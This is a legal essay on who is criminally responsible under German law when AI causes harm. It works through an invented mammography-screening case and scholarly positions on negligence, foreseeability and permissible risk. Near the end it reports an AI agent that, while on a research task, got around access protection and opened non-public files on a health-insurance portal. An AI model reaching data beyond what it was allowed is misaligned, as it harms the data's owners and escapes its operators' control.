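# Karsten Gaede on who is criminally responsible when AI causes harm

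## Karsten Gaede and the German law of negligent harm

Karsten Gaede is a German professor of criminal law at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg. In 2019 he published a short book on artificial intelligence (AI). When an AI system injures or kills someone, criminal lawyers have to settle who, if anyone, is guilty. The possible defendants are the developers who design and train the system, the manufacturer that puts it on the market, and the operators who use it or run it for others, such as a hospital and its doctors. These people seldom intend harm, so the charge is usually negligence (*Fahrlässigkeit*), which means causing foreseeable and avoidable harm by failing to take the care the law requires.

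Negligence can be hard to judge when the harm comes from a learning system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data and isn't fully written out by a programmer. The same general rules still apply to a programmer as to a careless driver or surgeon, and Gaede has written about them at length.

### Gaede's career and writings

Gaede has held his chair at Bucerius Law School since October 2014 and became managing director of its Institute for Medical Law in November 2017, according to his curriculum vitae, *Lebenslauf* (2022). The chair covers criminal law and procedure, including the criminal law of medicine, business and tax, according to the school's *Professor Dr. Karsten Gaede*. He also edits *medstra*, a journal of medical criminal law, and has been a licensed attorney since 2020.

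By page count, AI is a small part of the work in Gaede's list of publications, *Publikationsverzeichnis* (2022), and medical negligence is a large part. The AI book, whose title translates as "Artificial Intelligence: Rights and Punishments for Robots?", is 97 pages long, and in its subtitle Gaede calls for regulating AI beyond its mere application. Much of the rest of the list consists of commentaries, the reference works in which German lawyers explain a code section by section. Gaede wrote the commentary on sections 15 to 17 of the German Criminal Code (*Strafgesetzbuch*, StGB), which deal with intent, negligence and mistakes, and worked on another on section 13, which deals with omissions. In 2020 he published a new edition of a handbook on the criminal liability of doctors, and wrote 718 of its 1,329 pages. The list also announces a 188-page text on negligent killing and negligent injury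 in health care for mid-2022.

### What the statutes punish

Under section 15 StGB, only intentional conduct is criminal unless a statute expressly extends liability to negligence. For AI, the most important provisions that do so are sections 222 and 229. In Michael Bohlander and Ute Reusch's English translation of the *Criminal Code*, section 222 covers anyone who "causes a person's death by negligence" and carries up to five years in prison or a fine. Section 229 covers negligent bodily harm and carries up to three years or a fine. Under section 230, negligent bodily harm, unlike negligent killing, is prosecuted only if someone entitled to request prosecution does so or prosecutors see a special public interest in the case.

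Both offences require a death or an injury. A developer who tests a product badly commits neither if it happens to hurt nobody.

A company cannot commit them either, since German criminal law punishes human beings for their own guilt. A company instead faces a regulatory fine under section 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences (*Ordnungswidrigkeitengesetz*, OWiG), which KPMG's *Tightening of corporate sanctions* (2026) calls the central instrument for sanctioning companies. An attempt to replace this system with a separate corporate sanctions act failed after two legislative terms of debate, as Pohlmann & Company's *Effectiveness becomes law* (2026) recounts. On 26 May 2026 the federal government introduced a narrower bill that would quadruple the maximum fines. The bill's title concerns environmental crime, but the new ceilings would reach well beyond environmental cases, according to Mondaq's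 *Germany set to quadruple maximum corporate fines and codify statutory sentencing criteria* (2026). The higher fines would not settle the question of personal guilt. The old ceilings still applied when the Bundestag's legal affairs committee held its hearing on 6 July 2026, announced in Deutscher Bundestag's *Anhörung zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2026).

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A hospital uses a learning system to read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. The system marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist then reads the images and signs a report. After an update, the system stops marking one kind of tumour, and nobody at the hospital notices. The hospital's rules require the radiologist to read every image in full. But over the months he has come to trust the software, and he only glances at unmarked images. He signs an all-clear report for a patient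 who has this kind of tumour, and she dies of it.

At the trial, experts explain that a glance finds none of 100 such tumours, while careful reading finds 80 in time to save the patient. The other 20 are so faint that a careful reader also misses them, and those patients die in the same way and at the same time as they would after a glance.

Whether the radiologist is guilty of negligent killing depends on the elements of negligence. The criminal lawyer Tianyu Yuan goes through these elements for the programmers of learning systems in *Lernende Roboter und Fahrlässigkeitsdelikt* (2018) ("Learning Robots and the Negligence Offence"), and they also apply to a doctor who uses such a system.

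### Causation and the duty of care

Causation is a very wide net in German criminal law. An act counts as a cause if one cannot think it away without the harm disappearing too. Yuan sees no special difficulty here when a robot hurts someone, because whoever chose the learning method, wrote the code and supplied the training data set a condition for what the robot did. (He speaks of a single programmer for simplicity; in practice large teams share the work.)

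The mammography case is less clear-cut, since the tumour killed the patient and the radiologist merely failed to stop it. One can treat signing the report as the act, because signing it ended the examination and sent her home, and so was part of the chain of events that led to her death. A court might instead focus on what he failed to do. Section 13 would then apply. It makes failing to prevent a result criminal only if the person was legally responsible for preventing it and the omission is equivalent to a positive act. A doctor who has taken on a patient's screening would ordinarily bear that responsibility. But the court would have to ask at this stage whether careful reading would have saved her, a question that otherwise comes up later, under the duty-breach connection.

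The next element is breach of a duty of care, the standard of conduct that a careful person in the same role would meet. Courts look for this standard in statutes, technical norms and the established practice of a profession. If they find no specific rule, they ask how a prudent and conscientious member of the defendant's circle would have behaved. Yuan is rather scornful of this test. He says it sounds fine but gives people little they can recognise and follow, and the judge often ends up substituting his own good sense for everyone else's. This complaint has most force for developers. Medicine has long had professional rules, but when Yuan wrote in 2018, neither legislators nor industry associations had set standards of conduct for machine learning, and the best guidance came from the recommendations of large software companies.

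The radiologist's breach is therefore easy to find. He had a clear instruction to read every image and did not follow it. Breaking a rule does not automatically breach the duty of care, but this rule guards against the kind of error that software makes, and a careful radiologist would have followed it.

The answer would be different if sound medical practice allowed a quick look at unmarked images, the hospital had tested the system properly, and the radiologist had no reason to suspect the update. He would then have met the standard, and the death would be the outcome of a permissible risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), a danger that the law accepts because the activity is useful and the people involved took the required precautions. When such a danger leads to harm, nobody has been negligent. It therefore matters a great deal who sets the required precautions and how strictly, because each added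 precaution reduces the range of permissible risks.

### Foreseeability

The harm must also have been foreseeable at the time of the careless act. This means that a careful person in the defendant's role could have expected this kind of harm to come about in roughly this way, though not necessarily in every detail. German courts have been generous to the prosecution on this point, finding a death foreseeable even when the victim's rare blood-clotting disorder contributed to it.

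Yuan applies this to learning systems. An engineer may be unable to explain why a neural network, software made of many layers of simple connected units, ended up with the internal values it has. In Yuan's view, this technical "black box" may stay unexplained in court, because the legal concept does not require such detailed analysis. Other scholars dispute how far foreseeability extends when a system behaves in ways its makers did not expect.

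That dispute does little to help the radiologist. He did not know about the update and could not have explained why the system had stopped marking these tumours, but any radiologist knows that software can miss a tumour and that missing one at screening can be fatal.

### The duty-breach connection

The radiologist is difficult to prosecute at this point because section 222 requires that the death came about *by* negligence. Courts and much of the literature take this to require a link between the breach of duty and the result. This duty-breach connection (*Pflichtwidrigkeitszusammenhang*) exists only if the harm happened because of the careless act and would not have happened with proper care. To test it, the court asks what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. It may convict only if, with a probability bordering on certainty, the harm would not have occurred. Any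 real doubt counts in the defendant's favour, under the principle *in dubio pro reo*.

In the invented case, the court considers what would have happened if the radiologist had read the patient's images carefully. There is an 80 percent chance that he would have found the tumour in time, and a 20 percent chance that he would have missed it and she would have died anyway. Finding it in time was much more likely than not, but far from nearly certain. Because the court cannot rule out the same death, it must acquit him, even though it has found that he was careless and that the danger was foreseeable. It also cannot convict him of attempt, because under section 23 attempting a less serious offence is a crime only where the statute so provides, and section 222 contains no such provision.

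A considerable number of German scholars find this too strict. They follow the risk-increase theory (*Risikoerhöhungslehre*), which the criminal law scholar Claus Roxin founded. On this theory it is enough that the careless conduct raised the risk of the harm, compared with careful conduct. The arithmetic for the radiologist is short:

- With careful reading, 20 of 100 patients with such a tumour die.
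- With a glance, all 100 die.

His carelessness raised the risk of death from 20 to 100 percent. A court that followed Roxin could attribute the death to that carelessness and convict if the other elements of the offence were present.

On the same figures, if 100 radiologists each glanced at one such image, careful reading would have saved 80 of the patients. Under the courts' test, none of the radiologists would be guilty of negligent killing. Under the risk-increase theory, all 100 could be guilty, including 20 whose patients would have died even with a careful reading, and nobody can tell which 20. Yuan does not take sides. He observes that under either approach the judge has to reconstruct something that never happened, using models of human behaviour that are only more or less reliable and mostly lack any scale for measuring probabilities.

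He does think digital systems will make the reconstruction easier. A learning system often records the data it receives and how it responds, and engineers can simulate how a properly built version would have acted. Yuan's example is the fatal collision between a self-driving test car and a cyclist in March 2018. Investigators could establish that the car's sensors had detected the victim and that the car did not brake because programmers had switched off automatic emergency braking for testing.

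Something similar could decide the mammography case. The figure of 80 in 100 describes a whole class of tumours, but the court has to judge one, and the hospital will normally still have the images. If several experts examine them afresh and each sees the tumour at once, the doubt about this patient may shrink enough to make near-certainty possible. The experts would have to do this without knowing the patient's diagnosis, since a tumour is easier to find when one knows it is there. If they disagree, the doubt remains and still leads to acquittal. Rerunning the old version of the software would help less, because it would show what the system marked, not what a careful human reader would have seen.

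Two further points about attribution do not help the radiologist. First, the rule he broke must have had the purpose of preventing this kind of harm. That is plainly the purpose of a rule that obliges doctors to read every image, whereas a duty to keep records might serve only to secure evidence. Second, he cannot argue that the system is independently to blame and that this breaks the link between his conduct and the death. Yuan rejects that argument for programmers as long as robots are not autonomous in the human sense and the law does not equate their actions with human conduct, and his reasoning gives no ground for treating a doctor more leniently.

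### Personal culpability

So far the court has measured the radiologist against a careful person in his role. It now asks whether he, with his own abilities, could have met that standard and foreseen the death. An experienced specialist who skipped the reading out of habit has no defence here. A trainee in his first week on the ward might have one if he could not have recognised the tumour. Even then, the court would ask whether he should have taken on the task, since accepting work without the skill to do it can itself be negligent. Yuan expects this form of fault to become more important for programmers too, as their field develops recognised standards of training and competence.

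The verdict on the radiologist does not decide anyone else's case, because under Section 29 each party is punished according to their own guilt, irrespective of the guilt of others. A court would have to apply the same steps separately to the developer who released the update and the hospital manager who installed it without a test. The duty of care would differ for each, as would the answer about what proper care would have changed.

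## What Gaede says about human liability for AI

Nomos published Gaede's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), a short book on rights and punishments for robots, as volume 18 of its series on robotics and law. In the subtitle, Gaede calls for regulation "beyond mere application". From the subtitle alone, this could mean rules for how people develop AI or rules about the legal status of AI systems.

It also doesn't show how Gaede would assess the liability of the people who make and use AI. The library's record of the book contains nothing more, and no other title on Gaede's publication list up to July 2022 is about AI. These records don't show whether he thinks existing negligence law applies to developers, manufacturers and operators, what each of them must foresee when a system learns, or how far permissible risk limits their liability. They also don't show whether he accepts that there is a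 responsibility gap, the alleged situation in which a learning system does harm and no human can rightly be held responsible. Judging only from his work as a commentator on the general provisions on negligence and omission, he would presumably start from those provisions in a case about AI, but that doesn't show whom he would hold criminally liable.

Spilgies (2026), in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of a dissertation that favours punishing machines themselves, reports that most German monograph authors reject the idea, both under present law and as a reform. One of them, Ibold (2024), objects in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht* that it would relieve humans of responsibility. Gaede co-edits the series in which her book appeared, but that does not mean he shares her view.

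### Intent and the 2009 article

Gaede's earlier work also touches on when a person who knowingly risks other people's lives has killed them intentionally, a question the mammography case left aside. In 2009 he published an article on intent in the *Zeitschrift für die gesamte Strafrechtswissenschaft* (ZStW), a German criminal law journal. Its title translates roughly as "On the Way to Potential Intent? Problems and Justification of the Increasing Normativisation of the Intent Requirement". To normativise intent is to decide whether someone acted intentionally by judging their conduct against a legal standard, and not only by finding out what was in their mind. The subtitle mentions both the problems and the justification of this trend, so it doesn't show that Gaede simply opposes it.

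The dispute continues. The prevailing view, as Spilgies describes it, is that intent is a psychological fact, while the opposing view is that the law ascribes it to a person.

In German law, a person kills intentionally if they recognise death as a possible result and accept it, even if they don't want anyone to die. Lawyers call this conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*). Someone who recognises the same danger but seriously trusts that nobody will die is merely negligent.

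To extend the invented case, suppose a product manager at the manufacturer reads test results showing that the update no longer marks one kind of tumour, but releases the update anyway. At her trial, she says she was sure that radiologists would read every image in full, as their hospitals required.

If intent is a psychological fact, the court has to decide whether she actually believed this. The size of the danger is evidence that she didn't, and so are any usage records she had seen that showed radiologists only glancing at unmarked images. But if the court cannot rule out that she seriously trusted the radiologists, it cannot convict her of an intentional killing. On a strongly normative view of intent, the court could hold that anyone who knowingly creates so great a danger has accepted the deaths, whatever she believed at the time.

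Intentional killing under section 212 StGB normally carries at least five years in prison, which is the maximum sentence for negligent killing. The doubt that led to the radiologist's acquittal would not necessarily clear the product manager, because the court could still convict her of attempted intentional killing.

Now suppose that she never opened the test report, so she did not know about the defect but could have. German lawyers already speak of "potential" awareness of wrongdoing, meaning that a person who did not realise an act was unlawful can still be guilty if they could have realised it. Gaede's phrase "potential intent" would presumably extend this idea to the facts, though that reading is an inference. The manager could then be guilty of an intentional killing because of what she failed to find out. That would conflict with section 16 StGB, under which a person who is unaware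 of a fact that forms part of the offence does not act intentionally. The same section expressly preserves liability for negligence, so the court would still have to ask whether a careful product manager would have opened the report.

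## Where scholars divide on foreseeability and permissible risk

Developers of a learning system know before they sell it that it will sometimes do something nobody planned, but they don't know what it will do, when, or to whom. Criminal lawyers disagree about whether this general knowledge makes a later injury foreseeable, and about how much of the danger counts as permissible risk.

### Foreseeable unpredictability

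In *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* ("Intelligent Agents and Criminal Law"), Gleß and Weigend (2014) imagine a self-driving car that misreads a slightly dirty give-way sign and injures a cyclist. The manufacturer might argue that nobody could have foreseen this, because the car interpreted the sign by itself. One could conclude either that the people behind such a machine are never negligent, because they cannot predict its behaviour, or that they must expect anything, so that every kind of harm is foreseeable.

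Some scholars reject the idea that unpredictability excuses anyone. If a zoo director lets a tiger out and it bites a passer-by, he cannot plead that tigers are unpredictable. They apply the same reasoning to someone who releases a machine they cannot reliably control. Otherwise, they argue, neither human nor machine could be held responsible for the harm to the victim. They accept that foreseeability is then no longer an obstacle for the prosecution.

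The tiger comparison supports the claim that unpredictability alone is no defence, but it leaves open whether releasing the AI was wrong in the first place. Selling tested screening software, unlike letting a tiger loose, is permitted and useful.

That gap matters because someone who can foresee that an act may injure others, and goes ahead anyway, usually breaches their duty of care. If all harm from learning systems is foreseeable, every release of such a system looks negligent, however well its makers tested it.

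Sabine Gless (also spelled Gleß) took up this objection five years later with Wolfgang Wohlers in *Strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit für «smarte» Produkte* (2019), a paper mainly on Swiss law that also draws on German cases. They call the problem "foreseeable unpredictability" but still refuse to exempt manufacturers. However, they warn that treating every conceivable harm as foreseeable would in effect bring strict liability (liability without fault) into criminal law. It would also make such systems practically impossible to produce, including those that would save lives overall. Gleß and Weigend had already seen this danger, so the two papers differ more in emphasis than in result. In both, liability ultimately depends on the duty of care.

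Bijan Fateh-Moghadam begins with what the developer did wrong. In *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* ("Responsibility for Innovation in Criminal Law", 2019), he adopts Yuan's list of typical errors: a badly chosen model, unsuitable training data, or poor safety checks on the results. He regards these as ordinary production errors whose danger a developer can usually recognise from the start. He also insists that the individual defendant must have been able to foresee and avoid the harmful course of events.

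This approach is easier to apply because it ties foreseeability to a decision that a court can examine. In the mammography case, the developers could not have predicted which tumours the update would stop marking. But they would know that retraining a system can make it worse at something it used to do well, and that a tumour missed at screening can kill. The patient died in roughly that way. On any of these accounts, the manufacturer's staff would probably fail if they argued that the death was unforeseeable.

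### How much risk the law accepts

Gleß and Weigend propose weighing a technology's danger against its benefit and reducing the required care accordingly, so that not every release is negligent. They find it unfair for society to enjoy an innovation while using criminal law to place all the risk on its suppliers. People harmed by the remaining risk could still receive compensation from insurance or under civil law.

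The authors would be more lenient towards self-driving cars than towards toys and combat drones, which they consider less valuable to society, or vacuum cleaners, which are technically simpler. After sufficient testing, a manufacturer might be allowed to sell a car that had, in rare cases, stopped suddenly in unplanned situations. But where life and health are at stake, they want only a narrow exemption from criminal liability.

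There is good evidence of AI's benefits in mammography. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. (These are averages for all cancers in the trial and are unrelated to the invented figure of 80 in 100.) Per 1,000 cancers, AI support found 67 more at screening, without more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant.

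The result is a strong argument that a hospital may use such software, but a much weaker one for the update in the invented case. Gommers and colleagues studied radiologists who worked with a particular system, and their figures don't apply to a version that has stopped marking one kind of tumour, or to a radiologist who only glances at unmarked images. Even when a good system improves results on average, AI-supported screening will miss tumours in some women that two radiologists would have found. Calling that risk permissible means accepting those women's deaths because a greater number of other women will live.

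Fateh-Moghadam reaches permissible risk by a different route. He understands punishment as a way of confirming a rule that somebody has broken. A person who does something the law allows has broken no rule, so there is nothing to confirm, even if the act ends in disaster. He therefore rejects any criminal liability for the consequences of a permitted release as foreign to the system. On this view, permissible risk follows from the absence of a breached duty, rather than from a special exception for useful technology.

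In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. Gleß and Weigend also demand careful design, thorough testing and continuous monitoring, so a large benefit would not rescue a developer who skipped an obvious test. The difference would show where a further precaution is possible but expensive, and would delay a system that saves lives. Weighing benefits gives a court a reason not to require it. Fateh-Moghadam's argument applies only once someone has decided what the law requires. (He cites Gaede's book for the point that punishing a superintelligent machine would come too late, but not on the negligence of its makers.)

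In *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, a Würzburg dissertation on German law, Kızılırmak (2025) asks whether the law can treat these systems as permissible because of their benefits, "thereby resulting in a situation where no one is held liable". The preface also treats control as central to liability. This suggests, though the inference goes beyond the preface, that the law could sensibly accept errors nobody was in a position to prevent and still punish people for omitting checks they could have made.

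Gleß and Weigend also consider whether machine errors could one day become part of the general risk of life, like a branch that falls on a walker in a storm. They suggest that once driverless cars are commonplace, manufacturers and operators would be responsible only for avoidable errors in design or programming. The comparison fits medical screening badly, because a walker can see the storm and stay at home, but a patient has no way of knowing that a recent update changed how the hospital's software reads her images.

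### Who sets the limit

This leaves open who decides which precautions are enough. Products are usually judged against the state of science and technology. Engineers have built up detailed standards for hardware over decades, but Gless and Wohlers found in 2019, as Yuan had a year earlier, that machine learning lacked such standards. The questions they list as unsettled are when training data are suitable, how much data is needed, and what error rate is low enough.

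Where standards are missing, some scholars fall back on a general rule that anyone who creates a danger must take all reasonable precautions against it. They acknowledge that this rule has a weakness, because a criminal court hears the case after someone has died, and almost any risk can look unacceptable in hindsight. The court therefore has to judge the risk as it appeared before the harm occurred.

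Official approval is a stronger reason to treat a risk as permitted. If a product has passed a state approval procedure, Gless and Wohlers would not treat its release as a disapproved risk, unless the manufacturer had safety information that the authorities lacked. This argument applies only partly to mammography software, because in the EU a notified body, not a public authority, normally examines medical software before sale. A notified body is a testing organisation designated by a member state. Its certificate would help the manufacturer's staff in court unless they had withheld bad test results. A certificate for the old version would help little if the update introduced the defect.

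The EU AI Act will add more specific rules for high-risk systems, which generally include medical software that needs a notified body's assessment. It requires risk management, suitable training data, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Under the Act, people who oversee a system should also stay aware that they may rely on it too much, as the radiologist did. As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet bind the makers of AI medical devices, and they will not do so before August 2027. The Act's bans on certain practices and its provision on AI training for staff took effect in February 2025. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already obliges manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

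Once the high-risk rules apply, a criminal court will probably treat them like other safety rules. Whether the defendant followed them would be strong but not conclusive evidence of whether the defendant was careful. Until then, a court could still use the Act as a guide to what careful manufacturers do, but it could hardly convict someone merely for failing to meet a requirement that was not yet in force.

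Gleß and Weigend would rather have legislators or regulators set the permissible risk for each type of system and field of use. This takes more work than leaving courts to apply a flexible clause, but people would know in advance what they may do, and the decision would have democratic legitimacy. Another reason to agree with them is that a criminal court considering one patient's death hears little about the women whose cancers the same software found, so it is badly placed to decide how many missed tumours a society should accept.

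### Design, training and release

The manufacturer's duties begin with the choice of model and data and continue through testing. Gless and Wohlers say carmakers typically train an assistance system until its error rate is low enough, check it on separate data, and then freeze it before sale. They reject cars that go on learning individually on public roads, and argue that improvements should go through a controlled process and reach the cars as software updates. They also doubt that first delivery should still mark a sharp legal boundary, since the manufacturer knows from the outset that it will have to change important parts later.

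An update to the mammography system therefore needs the same care as the original release. Suppose the developers released an update because the overall detection rate had risen slightly, without checking the results for each type of tumour. That check would have shown that the system no longer marked one type. This is an error of evaluation in Fateh-Moghadam's sense, and the developers could hardly call the risk permissible when an ordinary comparison with the old version would have revealed it.

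Suppose they did make that comparison, using every suitable archive they could obtain, but the tumour was so rare that the archives contained almost no examples. They met the standard of their field and had no warning. On both accounts of permissible risk, they are not guilty of negligent killing, even though their update contributed to a death.

In the version of the case with the poor test, the prosecution still has to prove the duty-breach connection. Yuan expected simulations to make this easier. Fateh-Moghadam thinks that may be too optimistic, since learning systems remain largely black boxes and it is hard to establish how a properly built version would have behaved. The mammography case is simpler than most because the old software still exists, and experts can run it on the dead patient's images. If it marks her tumour, the court knows what the software would have done without the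 faulty update. The prosecution must then show with near certainty that the radiologist would have examined the marked area and that treatment would have saved her.

The radiologist's own carelessness does not automatically clear the developers. Gleß and Weigend give the example of a gun owner who leaves a weapon unsecured and can also be guilty of negligent killing if he can foresee that someone else will use it to kill. The developers could reply that they were entitled to rely on trained doctors to read every image. That defence is reasonable if they had no sign that doctors were failing to do so.

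### Monitoring and recall

After releasing a product, the manufacturer has to collect complaints, compare them and react to dangers. The Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*), Germany's highest criminal court, clarified how far this duty goes in criminal law when it decided the leather-spray case on 6 July 1990. As Gless and Wohlers recount, a group of companies began receiving reports in late autumn 1980 that people had fallen ill after using its sprays for shoes and clothing. The symptoms ranged from coughing and fever to life-threatening fluid in the lungs. The company found no manufacturing fault. It reversed a change to the recipe, but the reports continued.

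At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the chief chemist told the managing directors that tests had produced no evidence that the sprays were toxic. The directors decided to commission outside tests and improve the warnings on the cans, and to consider a recall only if those tests revealed a "genuine product defect" or a demonstrable risk to consumers. Further tests never identified the harmful substance, and people continued to fall ill. The recall came only in September 1983, after federal authorities intervened.

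The courts held the managers responsible, but the offence depended on the date of the meeting. As Gless and Wohlers summarise the outcome, the managers were guilty of negligent bodily harm for injuries from sprays that the company had made and delivered before the meeting. For sprays made and delivered afterwards, the courts convicted them of intentional bodily harm, because they now knew of the danger and carried on. Some cans had left the factory before the meeting, but customers bought or used them later. For these, the courts had to decide whether the managers had committed intentional bodily harm by failing to recall the sprays or warn people.

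The case weighs against a manufacturer that wants to understand its neural network before it acts. The managers never got the explanation they were waiting for, and this did not excuse them. By the same reasoning, the makers of the mammography system could not wait to act until they knew why it had stopped marking the tumours.

Some scholars object that a duty to recall a product presupposes a wrongful release. If the product seemed safe when it went on sale, the manufacturer did nothing wrong and, on this view, has no special duty to act later. Gless and Wohlers answer that the manufacturer is still the only party with the necessary information and expertise, and that consumers have to rely on it. Gleß and Weigend base the duty on the fact that the manufacturer lawfully created an increased risk, partly for its own profit. Both answers are convincing for software, where only the manufacturer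 can compare reports from all its customers and change the product remotely.

It is harder to say when the duty to intervene begins. Gless and Wohlers allow a short window after release, when the first signs of a problem may appear but do not yet call for an update or a recall. In screening, a single missed tumour is weak evidence of a problem, since almost 20% of cancers in the Swedish trial escaped detection even with AI. But if three hospitals each report a missed tumour of the same kind, all unmarked and all since the update, that is a pattern, and the manufacturer can investigate it quickly by running the old and new versions on the same images. The window should therefore be much shorter than for a chemical spray.

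If the comparison confirms the loss, the manufacturer has to warn hospitals at once and restore the old version or supply a corrected one. Gless and Wohlers regard a software update as a special form of recall. If a manager then leaves the defective version in use, a court may find conditional intent rather than just negligence. For each later death, though, the prosecution would have to show that a timely warning would have prevented it.

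### Use in the hospital

Fateh-Moghadam gives operators substantial duties, even when, like the hospital, they did not build the system and cannot look inside it. They must ask whether they may hand a task to an unsupervised system at all, and they must keep checking how well it performs. People who divide work may normally trust one another to be careful, but he does not extend this principle to learning systems, because they are not responsible persons. He compares them with animals, which a court has described as generally unpredictable sources of danger.

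Gless is less definite in her chapter on Swiss medical law in Baur, Gächter and colleagues (2024), *Entwicklungen im Medizinrecht*. She writes that using such a system is in some ways like working with a colleague, since doctors cannot fully retrace how it reached its result. Holding them liable for every error would punish them for things they could neither foresee nor avoid, but exempting them altogether would let them use the system however they liked. She adds that if AI proves better than humans, doctors may have to use it to avoid liability. The Swedish results bring that situation closer for mammography, so a hospital may not be able to avoid liability by leaving the software switched off.

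The hospital manager who installed the update has a fairly good defence for the period before the first reports. It is doubtful whether a careful hospital must repeat the manufacturer's tests, and the rule that radiologists read every image in full was a real safeguard. But a manager who delegates work must still supervise it. If the hospital's records showed that radiologists were spending two seconds on each unmarked image, the safeguard was not working, and the manager had reason to intervene.

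The manager loses that defence once there is a warning or the hospital notices a pattern itself. She then has to withdraw the update, tell the radiologists what it misses, and have them re-read the images they have signed off since it was installed. If she does nothing and another patient dies, she has clearly breached her duty. But she may benefit from the same doubt as the radiologist, since even a careful second reading might have missed the tumour. The prosecution would have a stronger case if the patient was screened after the warning, the hospital could have restored the old version by then, and that version marks the tumour on the patient's images.

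## Whether unpunished AI harm is a gap that needs new law

In the mammography case, a patient has died and the courts may convict nobody. Scholars often call this a responsibility gap, but they use the term for acquittals with different causes, only some of which point to a defect in the law. Everyone may have taken proper care. Someone may have been careless, but the prosecution cannot prove that this led to the death. Many people may have contributed a little, none of them enough for a conviction. Or the offence may require intent, and nobody had it.

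### Everyone took proper care

If the developers tested the update properly and the hospital and the radiologist followed sound rules, the death came from a permissible risk, and acquittal is the intended result. If the rules were too lax, legislators can tighten them for the next release, but they cannot fairly punish people who followed the old ones.

### Carelessness without proof

The radiologist's acquittal is harder to accept. He skipped a reading that would have saved four out of five such patients, and he is acquitted because this patient might have been the one in five it would not have saved. Ibold finds a real responsibility gap in this required link between the breach of duty and the harm. She thinks the gap arises because outsiders often cannot tell how the software reached its result, or who inside the manufacturer knew or did what, rather than because the machine is autonomous.

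Ibold concedes that the risk-increase theory would close much of this gap, but she rejects it because she doesn't think courts may lower the requirement by interpretation. In her view, unsatisfying acquittals have to stand unless the legislature changes the law.

Ibold is more flexible about proving what other people would have done. Suppose the developers are on trial for their poor test, and they argue that the radiologist might have ignored a mark even if the software had made one. The criminal law scholar Ingeborg Puppe would have the court presume that the radiologist would have done his duty, whatever the evidence about his habits. Ibold objects that a duty to do something doesn't show that a person would have done it. But experience shows that people mostly obey the law, so she lets a court assume that he would have done so unless the evidence points the other way. The radiologist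 was known to glance at unmarked images, which is weak evidence of how he treated marked ones. The assumption would probably hold, and the developers' argument would fail.

His own acquittal still follows from the rule that doubt favours the defendant, which is a deliberate choice, though a costly one.

### Many small contributions

*Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (Beck, 2020) uses a self-driving taxi as its main example of diffused responsibility. A programmer works on the car, the licensing authority checks it, and the manufacturer delivers it to its owner. The taxi driver relies on the car and watches a film. A white lorry is standing across the road with the sun shining on its tarpaulin, and the sensors don't react. The programmer had not thought of this possibility. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and seriously injures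 a pedestrian on the pavement.

Beck resists blaming the driver merely for being the last person who could have intervened. People use such systems to make up for their own limits and save themselves work, and a duty to check everything would defeat that purpose. Passive monitoring is also hard, and she cites an estimate that drivers of largely autonomous cars need 6 to 26 seconds to take over in an emergency. The "human in the loop" may be only symbolic, and the harder it is for that person to overrule the machine, the less reason she sees to attribute the result to them.

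Her argument is stronger for some of her other examples than for the taxi. She mentions Facebook staff who had three seconds to judge whether a post was hate speech, which is too little time for anyone to exercise much control. But the taxi driver chose to watch a film. If he was supposed to watch the road, he was careless, and the remaining question is whether he could have braked in time. The radiologist had enough time to judge the images. If the hospital had allowed him only three seconds for each one, the case against the manager who set the schedule would be much stronger than the case against him.

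A small contribution is not in itself a defence, because several people can each be guilty of the same negligent injury. Difficulties arise when people divide the work and rely on one another. Ibold accepts that specialists need not know what lies outside their role, and often cannot. German courts respond by starting with top management, which is responsible for everything and must still supervise what it delegates.

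Proof can fail even then. In an example that Ibold bases on the Boeing 737 MAX, an inspector examines an aircraft inadequately and it later crashes. His superior had neglected to supervise him, but only had to make spot checks and might have checked him on a different day. The court cannot be nearly certain that proper supervision would have prevented the crash, so it must acquit the superior of negligent killing.

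The legislature has already dealt with this problem for business owners. Section 130 OWiG allows a fine for inadequate supervision if proper supervision would have prevented an employee's breach or made it much more difficult. Under a law based on personal guilt, acquitting the individuals in such a case is the intended result. But the law would be defective if the company also escaped liability, since its own division of labour created the uncertainty.

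### No intent

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. This one was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a public interface, without a private account or password. The company says it noticed this in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. It informed the government on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*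 (2026).

Applying German law to this incident is a thought experiment, since the company is American and the portal Australian. The relevant offence would be section 202a StGB, which punishes anyone who, without authorisation, gains access to data not meant for them by overcoming the data's special protection. The offence requires intent, because the statute has no negligent version.

A court would first have to decide whether the files were specially protected, given that the agent reached them through a public interface. If they were, the court would look for a person with intent. An employee who told the agent to break in would have intent, as would one who recognised that it might break in and accepted this to get the research done. An employee who never considered the possibility, or who seriously trusted the agent to stay within its limits, would not be guilty, even if that trust was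 careless.

The legislature intended that acquittal, but requiring intent works badly for AI agents. Human intruders who get around a security barrier nearly always know they are doing it, so few avoid conviction for lack of intent. When an AI agent gets around one, there may be nobody who knows. Legislators therefore have a good reason to reconsider the offence, even if courts have to apply it as it stands.

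Courts could instead find intent more readily. In *Artificial Intelligence und Strafrecht*, his dissertation on manufacturers' liability, Schäfer (2024) argues that a manufacturer can act intentionally without knowing whom a system will harm, when or where, or how the error will arise inside it. In *Milan Schäfer*, a review of the book, Schiemann (2025) warns that if nobody can fully control such systems, courts might treat manufacturers as intentional offenders far more often than is appropriate, when negligence describes the wrong better.

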